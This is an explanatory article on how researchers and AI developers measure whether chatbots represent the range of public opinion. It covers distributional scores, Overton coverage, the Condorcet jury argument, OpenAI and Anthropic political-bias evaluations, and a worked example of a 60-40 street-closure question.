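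A good distributional score doesn't guarantee that a model preserves minority views either. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is 0.10, even though the model omits an answer that 10% of people gave. A second model that predicts 60%, 30% and 10% has the same distance but keeps all three answers. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.057 bits for the first model and 0.010 bits for the second, so it distinguishes them.

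### Presenting the range of views

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot presents several reasonable views in an answer, so it can give every user the same answer without pushing them all toward one view. Sorensen and colleagues argue that seeing several reasonable views encourages people to deliberate, and that an answer with only one view may reflect an arbitrary or biased choice by the model.

To measure this, Wu and Bodhwani define two quantities:

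coverage = reasonable views in the response / all reasonable views

validity = reasonable views in the response / all views in the response

A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, including ones that nobody holds. Validity would then fall.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage with 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented their view. The researchers grouped participants who voted similarly and treated each group as a viewpoint. A response counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it was at least 4.

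Their main score gives every viewpoint equal weight, and a second version weights each one by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, they found six viewpoints. A response that represented only the view that laws should be stricter, held by 61% of people, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the main version and about 0.66 on the weighted one. The main score depends on how finely the researchers divide opinion. If they split the mixed position into two without anyone's opinion changing, a response that represented both parts would score 3/7, or 0.43.

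The models scored 0.39 on average, or 0.48 with weighting. A response that covered exactly one viewpoint on each question would score 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question. If that viewpoint were always the largest, the weighted score would be 0.524, which only DeepSeek V3 exceeded. Most of the models therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Combining the best responses from all eight models would raise the main score to 0.69.

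These models date from 2024 and 2025. About 60 people answered each question, so each viewpoint was held by about ten people on average. A viewpoint held by 5% had about three, so a single rating could determine whether a model counted as covering it.

Covering more views may not make a chatbot look more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant and found a correlation of −0.41, so models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. But the comparison includes only seven models, and a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

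A common objection to presenting several views is that it creates false balance by making a fringe claim look as credible as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has, although they note that models in 2024 struggled to do this.

The harder problem is deciding which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". If 10% support were enough, a bad sample could make Holocaust denial count as reasonable, as the opt-in poll of young Americans would have done. Sorensen and colleagues allow additional restrictions, such as safety rules, that would exclude it, but then popularity is no longer enough to make a view reasonable.

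Coverage can also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' responses with individual claims from crowd discussions and reports that coverage falls when a user reveals a belief. A chatbot that presents both sides to a neutral tester may therefore give a one-sided answer to a user with firm views, who arguably most needs to hear the other side.

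### Is popularity evidence of correctness?

One view is that neither the spread nor the center of opinion is the right target for advice, because a survey records what people believe, and a common belief can be false. On this view, a chatbot should follow the evidence and, where the answer depends on values, explain what the user has to weigh.

Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. Critics of popularity as a standard would accept only the first part. The stated aims of AI developers come fairly close to the critics' position. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on any topic and try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That still gives consensus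 a role, and Anthropic doesn't specify whose consensus counts.

The claim that popularity is never evidence goes too far. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and each person independently gets it right with probability r. If a people answer "yes" and b answer "no", the odds in favor of "yes", starting from even odds, are

(r / (1 − r))^(a − b)

If each person independently has a probability r = 0.6 of being right, and 100 people split 60 to 40, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet used this reasoning in his jury theorem.

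These odds depend on r, however, and on the answers being independent. If r is 0.5, the odds stay even, and if it is 0.4, they are 3,300 to 1 against the majority. If all 100 people repeated what they had heard from a few politicians or news programs, their answers would carry little more information than those few sources. People often take political opinions from shared sources. Estimating r also requires other questions with known answers, which exist for facts but not for most disputes about values.

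A chatbot that rejects popularity as a guide therefore can't settle a question of value from evidence alone. The evidence may show that closing a street reduces traffic and hurts some shops, but not which effect matters more. If the chatbot still recommends something, it relies on value judgments from its developer or its training data. It can avoid this by presenting the main views, which makes its answer much like an Overton-pluralistic one.

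### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasize balance and objectivity over matching public opinion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models should behave. The default behaviors in the first version included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

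The headings of a later version of the Model Spec, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, keep objectivity as the default. One heading, "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", resembles steerable pluralism. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version also prohibits steering users by leaving out key perspectives. For instance, a question about climate policy should get both economic and environmental arguments. This requirement is close to Overton pluralism.

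Public opinion has some influence on these rules. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how models should behave on value-sensitive topics, then compared their preferences with the Model Spec. It made changes in response to some of the differences, but didn't adopt other changes because of practical difficulties. OpenAI used the preferences as advice, not as a target for the model's answers.

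OpenAI's test of political objectivity doesn't use survey shares. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. Another model grades each response from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
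- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

A chatbot that adopted the majority's opinion as its own would be penalized for the third fault. The fourth is the closest to low coverage in an Overton test. The Model Spec and examples written by OpenAI set the standard for a good response, so a low score means that a model meets the company's definition of objectivity. Even OpenAI's example responses didn't score 0. The GPT-5 models of 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

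Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts to test whether a model treats opposing requests alike, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican position on healthcare. A grading model checks whether both responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All of these models are now at least a generation old. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, but GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness ratings 92% of the time.

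A model can be even-handed across two conversations while being one-sided in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its responses acknowledged opposing views. Some of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay, so a one-sided response isn't necessarily a failure. The even-handedness score also doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, so the same pair of responses would get the same score whether the public were split 60–40 or 97–3.

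### One question with a 60–40 split

The Main Street question illustrates the four targets. As before, 60% of residents want to close the street to cars and 40% want to leave it open.

A chatbot can match the distribution by recommending closing the street in 60% of its conversations and leaving it open in the rest, or by telling everyone that opinion is split 60–40.

The rule of following a strong consensus doesn't apply here, because 60% is below the 80% that Taubenfeld and colleagues require. A chatbot that follows any majority, however small, always recommends closing the street.

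An Overton-pluralistic chatbot explains both positions in every answer. It might say that supporters expect cleaner air and safer walking, while opponents worry about deliveries and access for disabled people.

A chatbot that ignores popularity explains what happened to traffic, air quality and sales on similar streets, and which part of the decision depends on the user's priorities. It would give the same answer if 60% of residents wanted to leave the street open.

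The table gives the scores for three of these behaviors. Coverage is the average share of the two views that a response includes, and weighted coverage weights each view by its popularity. The chatbot that follows the evidence isn't in the table because its scores would depend on the evidence.

| Behavior | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Modal match | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
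| Recommends closing 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Always recommends closing | 0.40 | 0.24 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Always presents both sides | 1.00 | 1.00 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The chatbot that always presents both sides has the best coverage and the worst possible distributional scores. In the table, "both" counts as a separate answer, which no resident could choose in a yes-or-no survey, so the chatbot's distribution and the residents' don't overlap. If the researcher instead placed "both" halfway between "yes" and "no", the Wasserstein distance on the 0-to-1 scale would be 0.50, still larger than the distance for a chatbot that always recommends closure.

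Weighted coverage has the same weakness as accuracy. Among chatbots that give one side per answer, the one that always gives the majority's side scores highest.

Researchers can measure coverage on such a question with a simple label. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a model to classify each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other", so the share labeled "both" shows how often a chatbot presents two sides. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions unrealistic because real opinions are rarely so simple. Their own test can instead give a one-sided answer the higher score. If supporters and opponents each gave a balanced answer an average rating of 3.5, it would cover neither view and score 0, while a one-sided answer that pleased its own side would score 0.50.

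None of the metrics in the table can identify a chatbot that follows the evidence. A researcher would have to check its factual claims and whether its conclusion follows from them. The researcher could also tell the chatbot in one conversation that 60% of residents want to close the street, and in another that 60% want to leave it open. If its assessment of the proposal changed, popularity would be influencing the answer.

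The test format also affects which behavior a researcher sees. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models tend to give balanced answers to questions without a consensus when they write freely, but take definite positions when they judge other answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues simulated a user who insists on a clear answer by telling their models to recommend exactly one action. Under that instruction, a chatbot that normally presents both sides of the Main Street question might choose closure every time. It would then have full coverage in ordinary use but a total variation distance of 0.40 in the test.
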